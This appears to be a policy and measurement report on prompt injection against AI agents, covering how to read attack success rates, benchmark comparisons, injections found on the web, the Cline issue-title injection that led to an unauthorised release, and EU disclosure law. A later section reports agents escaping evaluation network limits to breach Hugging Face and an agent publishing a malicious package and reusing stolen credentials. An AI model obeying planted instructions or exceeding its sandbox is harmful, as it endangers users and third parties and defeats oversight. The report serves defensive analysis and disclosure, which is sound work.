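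Publishing has also brought Anthropic favourable coverage, including The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 and the title of Schneier's post. According to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Boris Cherny of Anthropic promoted the results, writing that the success rate of attacks dropped to "~0" with the model's training, probes and Claude Code's Auto Mode combined. Such praise was believable partly because Anthropic had published much worse numbers two months earlier.

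The developers do not appear to regard publication as a mistake. Anthropic repeated the 31.5% figure in its next card, alongside the better result for Sonnet 5, and disclosed a new weakness in Opus 5.5. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, then separate results for direct and indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 and a long paper on GPT-Red. If bad headlines had done serious harm, both companies would have had reason to publish less.

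All this evidence is about publicity, which may have little to do with sales. To show that withholding a rate helps sales, someone would need to find customers who rejected an agent because of its published rate and chose a competitor that had published none. Headlines support only the narrower claim that a developer that publishes no rate avoids one kind of bad coverage for a while.

The incentive to publish also depends on whether results are improving. A developer whose attack success rates are falling can publish a bad figure in May and cite it in July to show progress, but one whose rates are rising gets no such benefit. Voluntary reporting is therefore least dependable when an agent has become easier to attack, which is when its users most need the figures.

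## How to read an attack success rate

In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, without safeguards and with the model reasoning at length, about 45 of the attacker's 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). Both percentages describe the same successes, so a developer could honestly quote the lower one and a critic the higher one.

Which rate matters more depends on the attacker. Someone who hides an instruction on a public web page gets about one attempt at each agent that reads it, so the per-attempt rate is the better guide to how many agents will follow it. Someone who wants one company's tax documents can keep sending emails, so the scenario-level rate is more relevant. But 200 hostile emails would be hard to send unnoticed, so the risk to that company probably lies between the two rates.

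### Attempts and scenarios

The table gives Anthropic's results for Opus 5 on three surfaces. Where a cell has two figures, the first is with extended reasoning and the second is without it.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | None | 0.56%; 0.41% | 13; 8 (of 40) |
| Coding | 200 | Probes | 0.18%; 0.18% | 4; 4 (of 40) |
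| Computer use | 200 | None | 0.54%; 0.39% | 1; 1 (of 14) |
| Computer use | 200 | Probes | 0.25%; 0.43% | 1; 1 (of 14) |
| Browsing | 10 | None | 3.70%; 4.30% | 11; 15 (of 129) |
| Browsing | 10 | Auto mode | 0%; 0% | 0; 0 (of 129) |

The unprotected model looks much safer at coding than at browsing when measured by the share of attempts that succeed (0.56% against 3.70%), but much less safe when measured by the share of scenarios with at least one success (32.5% against 8.5%). The order reverses because the attacker had 200 attempts at each coding scenario and only ten at each browsing one. Splitting the 8,000 coding attempts into 800 batches of ten gives a fairer comparison. The 45 successes would fall in at most 45 batches, or 5.6%, which is below the 8.5% for browsing. With ten attempts each, the model therefore looks safer at coding on both measures, although the scenarios and attacks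 still differ.

An average can also differ from the success rate in every scenario tested. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, for a reported average of 0.54%, but all the successes were in the same scenario. The attacker succeeded 7.5% of the time there and never in 200 attempts at each of the other 13. A company whose agent does work similar to the vulnerable scenario should plan for a rate of about 7.5% rather than the average.

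Scenario counts have a different weakness, because they treat a scenario with one success in 200 attempts the same as a scenario with 150. When Anthropic added probes to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from eight to 11. This rise was probably due to chance rather than the probes, since a scenario with a very low success rate can produce a success in one run of 200 attempts and none in the next. Anthropic gave the same explanation for a similar rise with Opus 4.8. With only 14 computer-use scenarios, a success in one more scenario raised the scenario-level rate from 50.0% to 57.1%.

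For judging how Opus 5 handles coding work in general, the sample size is the 40 scenarios, not the eight thousand attempts. If the scenarios were a random selection of such work, 13 successes out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The same caution applies to contests. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for attacks on agents with connected tools, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is presumably that narrow because it was calculated as if every attempt were separate evidence, but the attempts came from a few hundred people working on 18 scenarios. Another 18 scenarios could easily produce a rate outside that interval.

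Contest rates also depend on what the organisers count as an attempt. In that contest, participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The organisers divided successes by all tries, which gave an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would give 12.8%. The 3.2% rate may miss some successes, since nobody judged the attacks that participants chose not to submit.

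Journalists also have to choose among these rates. VentureBeat's headline about Opus 4.8 used 31.5%, the share of browser attacks that succeeded with extended reasoning on. The same table also listed 62.8%, the share of scenarios with at least one success, and 17.8%, the share of attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning off.

### What repeated attempts add

Readers often use the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, to turn a success rate per attempt (p) into the risk from an attacker who makes k attempts. The Gray Swan benchmark that replaced Agent Red Teaming allows a check, because Anthropic published rates for one attempt and for 15:

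| Model | One attempt, reported | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

Rounding could explain most of the gap in the first row, but not the gap in the last row. The formula's error grows with the number of attempts. On the older benchmark, according to The Decoder, a single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the reported rates were 33.6% and 63%.

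The formula fails because p varies between scenarios. In some scenarios an attacker usually succeeds within a few attempts, while in others every attempt fails. For example, if attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 14% of the time in 22% of scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate per attempt would be 3.1% and the average chance of success within 15 attempts would be about 20%. Both match the published figures.

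Other assumptions match the published figures equally well. Each attempt might succeed 24% of the time in a tenth of scenarios and 0.8% of the time in the others, which also gives a success rate of about 3.1% after one attempt and 20% after 15. After 100 attempts, the rate would be about 60% under these assumptions, compared with 22% under the earlier ones. The published figures don't show which assumptions are closer to the truth, so a rate for 15 attempts is not a reliable guide to the rate for 100.

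The formula gives too high a figure when scenarios differ in difficulty and the attacker doesn't learn. The figure can be too low when the attacker does learn, as the search program of Nasr and colleagues did, because later attempts are then better than the first. The Gray Swan benchmark replays fixed attacks, so the attacker doesn't learn over its 15 attempts.

### Scores on the Gray Swan benchmark

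The 2.0% for Opus 5 is a probability, presumably averaged over many possible sets of 15 attempts. It can't be the share of scenarios in which some attack worked, because the benchmark has 28 scenarios and a single vulnerable one would be 3.6%. It is also not comparable with the 13 out of 40 from the coding test.

Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.6% of cases against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. The Decoder also reports a rate of 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. The lowest rate for a model from another developer was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. The rate was 20.8% for GPT-5.5, 30.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6.

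Which Claude model looks more secure depends on the test. Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on this benchmark and in the computer-use test, where 2.25% of attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded. But Sonnet 5 did better in the coding test (0.31%) and, without safeguards, in the browser test (0.93%). The benchmark score alone would therefore mislead someone choosing between them for a browser agent.

Gray Swan has since published newer scores in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rates, at 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, at 94.3%. Dziemian and colleagues planned to renew the scenarios and attacks every quarter, so Argon's 2.3% and the 2.0% that Opus 5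 scored in July may come from different tests, and it would be unwise to rank the two models by these figures.

Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* repeats the 2.3% and 2.5% figures but leaves out the 15 attacks. A reader who mistook 2.3% for the success rate of a single attack could use the formula to conclude that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed about 29% of the time. The actual rate for a single attack could be as low as 0.16%.

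### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

With auto mode on, none of the 1,290 browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. Auto mode combines Anthropic's probes with its classifier for dangerous actions. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If 2.3% of all possible scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 scenarios would include no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time, because 0.977^129 is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound is therefore 2.3% of scenarios. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same bound.

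If the agent resists the first attempt at a scenario, it will probably resist the next nine, so the ten attempts are not independent evidence. It would therefore be a mistake to divide three by all 1,290 attempts, which would give a much lower bound of 0.23%.

Even the 2.3% bound holds only if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, and they were not. Anthropic selected environments in which the agent was certain to see the attack, and professional red-teamers wrote the attacks. Most web pages contain no attack, so the test is far more hostile than ordinary browsing. But the red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, as Anthropic explained when it introduced the test in May 2026. They could not look for weaknesses specific to Opus 5 or find a way around auto mode as it stood in July. A determined attacker with access to the current product could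 therefore succeed more than 2.3% of the time.

The zero also reflects the safeguards more than the model. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 either, and only two succeeded against Opus 4.8, one with extended reasoning and one without it. Without safeguards, attackers had at least one success against Mythos 5 in 71 of the 129 scenarios, and against Opus 5 in only 11. Since auto mode stopped every attack on Mythos 5, it is not surprising that it also stopped those on Opus 5. The Decoder credited Opus 5 in its headline, but explained in the article that the zero depended on auto mode.

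### Which safeguards were on

Anthropic has published two different browser results for Opus 4.8 with safeguards. In May, it reported that with extended reasoning, 0.5% of attempts succeeded and 3.9% of scenarios (five of 129) had at least one success. In July, it reported success in 0.08% of attempts and in one scenario for the same model. These rates correspond to six or seven successful attempts in the May results and one in the July results.

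The model and the attacks appear to have been the same both times, since the two system cards report identical results without safeguards. The difference most likely comes from the safeguards. The July result is for auto mode, which adds the classifier, while the protection described elsewhere in the May card consists mainly of probes. This explanation is unconfirmed because the May card labels its browser results only "with safeguards" and does not list exactly which ones were on. Chance may also have contributed, since the number of successes with extended reasoning off rose from zero to one between the two cards.

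A press report that quotes 0.5% and one that quotes 0.08% can therefore both be accurate. A customer who runs Opus 4.8 with probes but without auto mode should probably expect a rate closer to 0.5%.

Safeguards also don't protect every model equally. In the May browser test, they lowered the per-attempt rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 50.7% to 23.6%, but attackers still succeeded at least once in 46.5% of scenarios. Safeguards also helped less outside the browser. When Opus 4.8 operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, they lowered the rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%. A company can't assume from one model's near-zero browser result that the same safeguards will protect an older model, or the same model on a different task.

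### Two results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI and Anthropic have published seemingly contradictory results for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI replayed attacks that people had written for a Gray Swan contest, and none succeeded against GPT-5.6. Anthropic reports that attacks from a later Gray Swan competition succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time in one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts.

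OpenAI used attacks from the contest with 464 participants. It dates the contest to the last quarter of 2025, although the paper about it appeared in 2026. Anthropic used attacks from the benchmark that Gray Swan released in the first quarter of 2026.

| | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Written by people for models available in 2025 | 1,130 newer attacks, chosen because they worked on several models |
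| Scenarios | Connected tools only | 28 new scenarios: connected tools, coding and computer use |
| Attempts | Replays, number per attack not stated | Up to 15 |
| Model | "GPT-5.6", at roughly high reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, with extended reasoning |
| Safeguards | Not stated for this test | Whatever OpenAI's public service includes |
| Who reported it | The model's developer | A competitor, using Gray Swan's benchmark |

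The number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, because even a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time in Anthropic's test. If OpenAI had replayed just 150 attacks with that success rate, it would have seen four or five successes on average, with about a 99% chance of at least one.

Safeguards don't explain the difference either. If OpenAI's public service has any, they would have lowered the rate Anthropic reported. The range of surfaces is also an unlikely cause. In the 2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were most vulnerable when they used connected tools, the only surface OpenAI's replay covered.

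The most plausible reason is the attacks themselves. Contestants wrote the older attacks for earlier models, most of which had extended reasoning switched off. Their most successful technique was to plant fake reasoning, and Dziemian and colleagues doubted it would work as well on models that reason before they act. OpenAI then replayed the attacks on a model that reasons and that it had trained heavily against fake reasoning.

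OpenAI's set may also have lacked some of the strongest attacks. Under Gray Swan's rules for sharing attacks with developers, OpenAI would not have received the 44 that broke Claude Opus 4.5, which also worked best on other models. However, OpenAI could have asked Gray Swan to run the full benchmark, and Wallace and colleagues do not say which attacks they used.

Both results can therefore be correct. GPT-5.6 resists a particular collection of older attacks but remains vulnerable to some newer ones. OpenAI's other results are consistent with this. GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of attempts on a copy of the 2025 contest, and OpenAI's average failure rate for indirect injection was 3.77%. These figures come from different attacks, so their closeness to Anthropic's 3.1% may be a coincidence, but OpenAI's evidence as a whole does not support a claim of immunity.

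The two developers also report different amounts of progress in OpenAI's models. According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.6 was more resistant than OpenAI's earlier models in every evaluation they ran. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, the attack success rate within 15 attempts barely fell, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One possible reason is that training against GPT-Red helped mainly with the kinds of attack that GPT-Red writes. Another is that GPT-5.5 had already gained most of the benefit, because OpenAI had trained it against earlier versions of GPT-Red.

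Each company published the result that favours its own models, but the newer benchmark is more informative about the attacks that GPT-5.6 is likely to face now. Anthropic didn't write the attacks or give its own models extra safeguards in the test. Gray Swan has both sets of attacks, so it could resolve most of the remaining uncertainty. It would need to run both sets on GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 with the same reasoning settings, the same number of attempts and no safeguards, then publish the results for each scenario.

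## Attacks and failures seen in deployed agents

Benchmarks and contests measure how agents respond to attacks written for a test. They can't show how often agents encounter attacks in ordinary use, or what those attacks are meant to achieve. In 2026, several groups tried to find out by searching web pages for instructions addressed to AI systems.

### Prompt injections on the open web

Three of these groups published enough detail to compare. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and reported its findings in April 2026. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March on injections in the company's telemetry. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, plus a few thousand pages from two services that scan internet-connected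 machines.

| | Google | Unit 42 | Khodayari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Monthly archives of two to three billion pages each | Not published | 1.2 billion web addresses |
| Method | Search for known phrases, sort the matches with Gemini, check the results by hand | Company telemetry; detection method not described | Search for 3,963 phrases, review the matches by hand |
| Injections found | Not published | 12 cases described; total not published | 15,387 on 11,722 pages |
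| Share with a harmful aim | Not published | About 38% rated high or critical | About 1% aimed to run harmful commands or extract data |
| Did any agent obey? | Not tested | Not tested; no confirmed success known against agents that check adverts | 81 of 5,200 laboratory runs; no deployed agent tested |

Prompt injections are rare on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 Common Crawl pages, or about one page in 124,000. About half of their initial matches were harmless text, such as tutorials on prompt injection. Google also had trouble with harmless matches.

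Most of the confirmed injections were probably not aimed at users. About 55% were instructions to produce useless output, such as random numbers. Others were instructions not to reuse the site's content, or to do a task that would expose a visitor as a bot. Site operators wrote about 80% of the confirmed injections, which suggests that many wanted to deter or detect programs that copy their pages. Only 1.4% came from comments and other user contributions, the route Brave used in its attack on Comet. However, Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where such comments would be more common.

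The shares of injections classed as harmful in the table differ so much partly because the researchers defined harm differently. Unit 42 grades an injection by the damage it would do if it worked, so a hidden line telling an agent to delete its database counts as critical. Google found similar instructions and judged that most came from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Unit 42's 38% also includes attempts to promote fraudulent sites and to get scam adverts approved. Khodayari and colleagues counted promotion separately, as reputation manipulation, which made up about 10% of the injections they found.

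Some of the injections were clearly criminal. In December 2025, Unit 42 found a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. Other pages tried to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account or buy running shoes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites seeking cryptocurrency payments. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes attempts to steal access keys.

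Google saw the number of malicious injections rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in size between the monthly archives. Many of the injections on the web are not new. When Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their Common Crawl pages, about two-thirds of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection.

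Google described the attacks it found as unsophisticated and saw little use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search for well-known phrases is best at finding crude attacks. An injection written to look like an ordinary business message would avoid those phrases. Web archives also don't contain private email, so the findings don't show how often anyone tries the inbox attack.

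Attackers can also place instructions in the add-ons that people install for their agents. The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool's description) in 26% of the agent skills it had flagged as suspicious, and in 22% of the flagged servers that connect agents to tools. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't measure how common hostile add-ons are overall.

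### Whether models obey what is on the web

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 100 different real injections work. They presented the page containing each one in four formats and asked 13 models to summarise it. The models followed the injected instruction in 1.6% of the 5,200 runs. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for models whose weights are not public.

Models also obeyed injected instructions more often when they received only the page's text (3.9% of the time) than when they received its HTML code (1.1%), which can reveal that an instruction is hidden from human readers. But the longer formats caused more errors because some pages were too long for a model to take in. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore failure to do the task. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

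These tests show that some of the injections now on the web can influence a model, but not that anyone has hijacked a deployed agent with them. The models only had to write summaries and had no tools to misuse, and most of the injections asked for something trivial.

### The unauthorised Cline release

Evidence of successful hijacks is much harder to find than evidence of attempts. The case of Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installs by its developer's count, is unusually well documented because much of it happened in public.

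In December 2025, Cline's developers added a second agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues people posted on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the agent could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction in an issue's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. The agent did not hold the keys for publishing Cline, but it shared temporary storage with an automated nightly job that did. An attacker could leave files there for the job to run, and so steal the keys.

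The following dates come from *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury used an AI tool to reconstruct the attack and recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline starts using the agent that sorts issues. |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email. |
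| 8 and 18 January | Khan writes to a Cline developer, then to the chief executive. Neither replies. |
| 28 January | An unknown person opens an issue with an injection in its title. The issue is closed about five minutes later. |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly job fails in a way that suggests tampering. |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and begins replacing its keys, but deletes the wrong key for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. |
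| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they hold working Cline keys. Khan warns Cline. |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every key and found no unauthorised releases. |
| 17 February | Someone uses the old npm key to publish Cline 2.3.0. Cline releases a clean version about eight hours later and revokes the key. |

Rizwan confirms that Cline did not address Khan's report until Khan went public, 39 days after sending it. The injection appeared 27 days after the report, so a reply within three weeks could have prevented the attack. Khan's report was private, but he had tested the attack on a public copy of Cline's project, and Bargury concluded that the attacker probably found it there.

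The altered release installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on users' machines without their permission. Likhith (2026) put downloads at about 4,000. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher at Endor Labs considered the overall impact low, partly because the release did not start OpenClaw's background service. Rizwan reports that the attacker took no user data. But the attacker could have used the same key to distribute malware instead.

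Cline's issue-sorting agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in Gray Swan's 2026 contest. When Khan tested an injection on his own copy of the project, the model ran his code every time, though he does not say how many tests he ran. The injection presented the code as a routine tool that the agent needed. An attacker can refine one injection on such a copy until it works reliably, so a good contest result offers limited protection.

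The evidence linking the injection to the release is strong but circumstantial. No published record shows that the agent acted on the issue of 28 January, and Khan called the agent only the most obvious way in. Bargury suspects that the attacker was a bug bounty hunter, because the same account had recently tested a project that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters to attack. The payload was also harmless, which is consistent with that explanation.

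The title of OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes an unauthorised release and does not mention prompt injection. Anyone counting prompt injection incidents by searching advisory titles would miss it.

### From an attempt to harm

A planted instruction does harm only if an agent reads it, the model follows it, safeguards fail to stop the resulting action, and the agent has permission to do something damaging. Web searches count planted instructions, while news reports usually start from the damage. Few published figures link the number of planted instructions to the damage they cause.

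As a rough calculation, suppose a company's agents open 100 million web pages a day, and one page in 124,000 contains an injection, as in the Common Crawl sample. The agents would encounter about 800 injections a day. If 1.1% of those aimed to run harmful commands or extract data, that would be about nine a day. If models followed 0.6% of those nine, the company would see fewer than two hijacks a month, even before any safeguards.

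The true number could be much higher or lower. Injections are less common on the most popular sites, which agents probably visit more often. But attackers can send a link or an email to the agent they want to reach, and a carefully written attack would succeed far more often than 0.6% of the time. The calculation also treats every agent alike, whatever its permissions.

Reports of criminal activity often leave the same gap. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) covers a report by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, on a group known as TeamPCP. The group stole credentials for AI services, and its techniques included prompt injection against coding assistants and AI security scanners, but the article does not establish whether the injections worked. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that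 criminals are developing tools for attacking agents. Both articles are good evidence that criminals intend to attack agents, but not of how often the attacks succeed.

### The records that developers keep

The best evidence would come from the logs of the companies that run agents. A full log contains the email or web page that the agent read, any warning from a detector, the actions the model requested, and whether the harness carried them out. A developer can use it to trace an attack from the planted text to the damage. Outsiders usually see only the planted text or only the damage. Unit 42 says it grades attacks by intent because defenders have "limited defensive visibility" into which techniques succeed.

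Developers rarely publish counts from these logs. Google runs Gemini, but for its study it searched Common Crawl, a public web archive, instead of records of Gemini's own encounters with injections. Google said it chose Common Crawl because it is easy to access and makes the results reproducible. These reasons are sound, since outsiders can repeat the search, which they couldn't do with private records. However, the study doesn't show how often Gemini encountered injections or what it did next.

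Developers have other reasons to be cautious about publishing this data. Logs contain customers' emails and files, details of successful attacks could help other attackers, and a count of hijacks could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The first two reasons apply much less to totals than to logs.

Logs can also miss attacks. An email that fools both the model and the detector may leave a record that looks like normal work. A developer can partly correct for this by running newer detectors over old logs, if it has kept them. Some agents run on customers' own machines, where the developer may have no record at all.

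Cline checked for active keys on an npm page that listed none, but the page did not show the stolen one. On 11 February, Cline correctly said that no unauthorised releases had appeared, but it was wrong to say that all the old keys no longer worked. The attacker used one of them six days later.

The Cline case also suggests that known incidents are a skewed sample. Khan could watch the nightly job fail, and Bargury could recover the issue, because the project and its history were public. If an email made an office agent forward tax documents, the evidence would be in a private mailbox and the developer's logs, which outside researchers could not search.

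### Failures without an attacker's instructions

Some of the most serious failures of 2026 did not involve prompt injection. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, the agents escaped the test's network restrictions, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and gained access to private projects and credentials. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

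No outsider had planted instructions for these agents. A low attack success rate for prompt injection therefore provides no information about the risk of this kind of failure. An agent could ignore every injected instruction and still break into another company's systems while pursuing the task its own developer had set.

Anthropic had a similar failure when Claude Mythos 5, also during an evaluation, published a malicious package to a public Python software registry. SC Media reports that the test's setup instructions referred to a package that did not exist. The agent's version ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including a security scanner whose credentials the agent then used to enter the scanner owner's systems. The text that prompted the attack was in the agent's own instructions, and whoever wrote it apparently had no hostile purpose.

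An agent can also cause damage without breaking into anything. Mandiant described an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to an online service in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. A spending limit would have contained the loss, whether a fault or a hostile invoice started the loop. Limits on network access and credentials similarly help against both hijacked agents and agents that exceed their task unprompted, but a prompt injection test checks those limits only for the actions that the attacker's text leads the agent to try.

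## What developers must disclose and what can reasonably be asked

Developers hold most of the logs that would show how often attackers hijack agents, and publish little from them. Since September 2026, an EU law has required some developers to report successful attacks to the authorities. Other laws, codes and pledges call for AI developers to provide safety information, but none of those discussed here requires developers to tell customers how often prompt injection works on their agents.

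### Reporting attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products. Most of the rules apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. An actively exploited vulnerability is a flaw that a malicious actor has used against a system without its owner's permission. Severe incidents include those that put malicious code into the product.

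According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* page of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for a severe incident.

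These reports go to a national response team and usually to ENISA, but not to the public. However, the Act (available on EUR-Lex) requires the manufacturer to tell affected users what has happened and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is slow to do so, the national team may tell them instead.

Whether the Act covers an agent depends largely on where its software runs. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on this in July 2026. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under this guidance, the Act covers software people install on their own devices, such as apps and browser extensions, but generally not applications they use only through a web browser.

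An installed agent usually relies on a model that runs on a company's servers. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, such remote processing counts as part of the product only if the product can't perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer designed it or took responsibility for its design. The guidance's main worked examples are a banking app, a thermostat, an e-reader, an industrial robot and a cellular network, so developers have to reason about agents largely by analogy.

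The table applies the guidance to the kinds of agent that researchers have attacked. Its entries are interpretations that no authority has ruled on.

| Kind of agent | Does the reporting duty apply? |
|---|---|
| Coding agent installed on a programmer's computer, such as Claude Code | Probably, and the developer's own hosted model probably counts as part of the product |
| Browser with a built-in agent, such as Atlas or Comet | Probably; browsers also face stricter assessment from December 2027 |
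| Browser extension, such as Claude for Chrome | Probably |
| Installed agent that uses another company's hosted model | Probably for the agent; unclear for the model |
| Agent that people use only through a website | Generally not |

A developer could therefore have to report an inbox attack on an agent installed as an app, but not the same attack on one opened in a browser tab. A developer that offers both versions would presumably have to report a flaw in the servers that both use.

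The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include a model's tendency to obey planted instructions. But the duty to report an exploited vulnerability applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. A researcher who attacks their own test account provides no such evidence, so most of the flaws that outsiders demonstrated in 2025 and 2026 would not have qualified. EchoLeak, for example, would probably not have been reportable, since Microsoft said that no attacker had taken data through it.

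Cline would probably have had to report the unauthorised release as a severe incident if it had happened after 11 September 2026 and if Cline's business brought its open-source software under the Act. The attacker installed only a harmless program, but the definition includes incidents "capable of leading to" malicious code. Cline would have had 24 hours to send a warning and would have had to give the likely root cause in its final report.

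Such reports could eventually provide part of the incident count missing from the public record. ENISA must prepare a report on trends in the notifications every two years, with the first due by September 2028. The agency could include the number of incidents that began with prompt injection, but it does not have to use that category.

The count will also depend on how closely developers monitor their agents, since those that monitor poorly may notice fewer attacks and so have fewer to report. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) explains that a manufacturer becomes aware of an event when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, and that the reporting platform does not record when this happened. A customer complaint or a press report can start the reporting period, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA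 reporting obligations*.

### What changes in December 2027

From December 2027, once manufacturers have released a fix for a vulnerability, they will have to publish a description of the flaw, identify the affected product and explain how severe the flaw is. This would settle part of the dispute over advisories for Claude Code, because publishing the corrected code would no longer be enough.

Manufacturers will also have to test their products regularly. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that, under the guidance, they must check whether new threats call for new tests, and can't just repeat the same ones unchanged. For an agent, repeating a fixed set of old prompt injections would be unlikely to meet this requirement for long.

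Customers may see little of the test results. The Act requires manufacturers to keep test reports in technical documentation for the authorities. Customers' instructions must mention any known or foreseeable circumstance that could lead to significant security risks, but a developer might argue that a general warning about prompt injection is enough.

The rule that products must have no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when they go on sale fits prompt injection badly. On a strict reading, a system card that reports a 2% attack success rate could be evidence that the developer broke the rule, and hardly any agent that reads email could comply. According to the guidance, manufacturers cannot eliminate risk and should reduce what remains to an appropriate level, which suggests a milder reading. But until the authorities apply the rule to an agent, a cautious lawyer could well advise a developer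 to publish fewer such figures.

### The AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a voluntary code of practice released in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

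Before releasing a model, these companies send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and protections, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report could include prompt-injection results, but the chapter concentrates on much larger dangers. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

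The code also requires security measures, but most of them protect the model. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists examples such as keeping intruders off the developer's network, protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insiders. These measures help prevent theft of the model, but they do little to protect a user whose agent reads an email containing malicious instructions.

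The code's incident rules could apply to a prompt injection that did enough damage. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An injection that made an agent shut down part of a power grid would qualify, but the theft of one company's tax documents probably would not.

The AI Act comes closest to addressing prompt injection in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. But the EU has postponed the rules until December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

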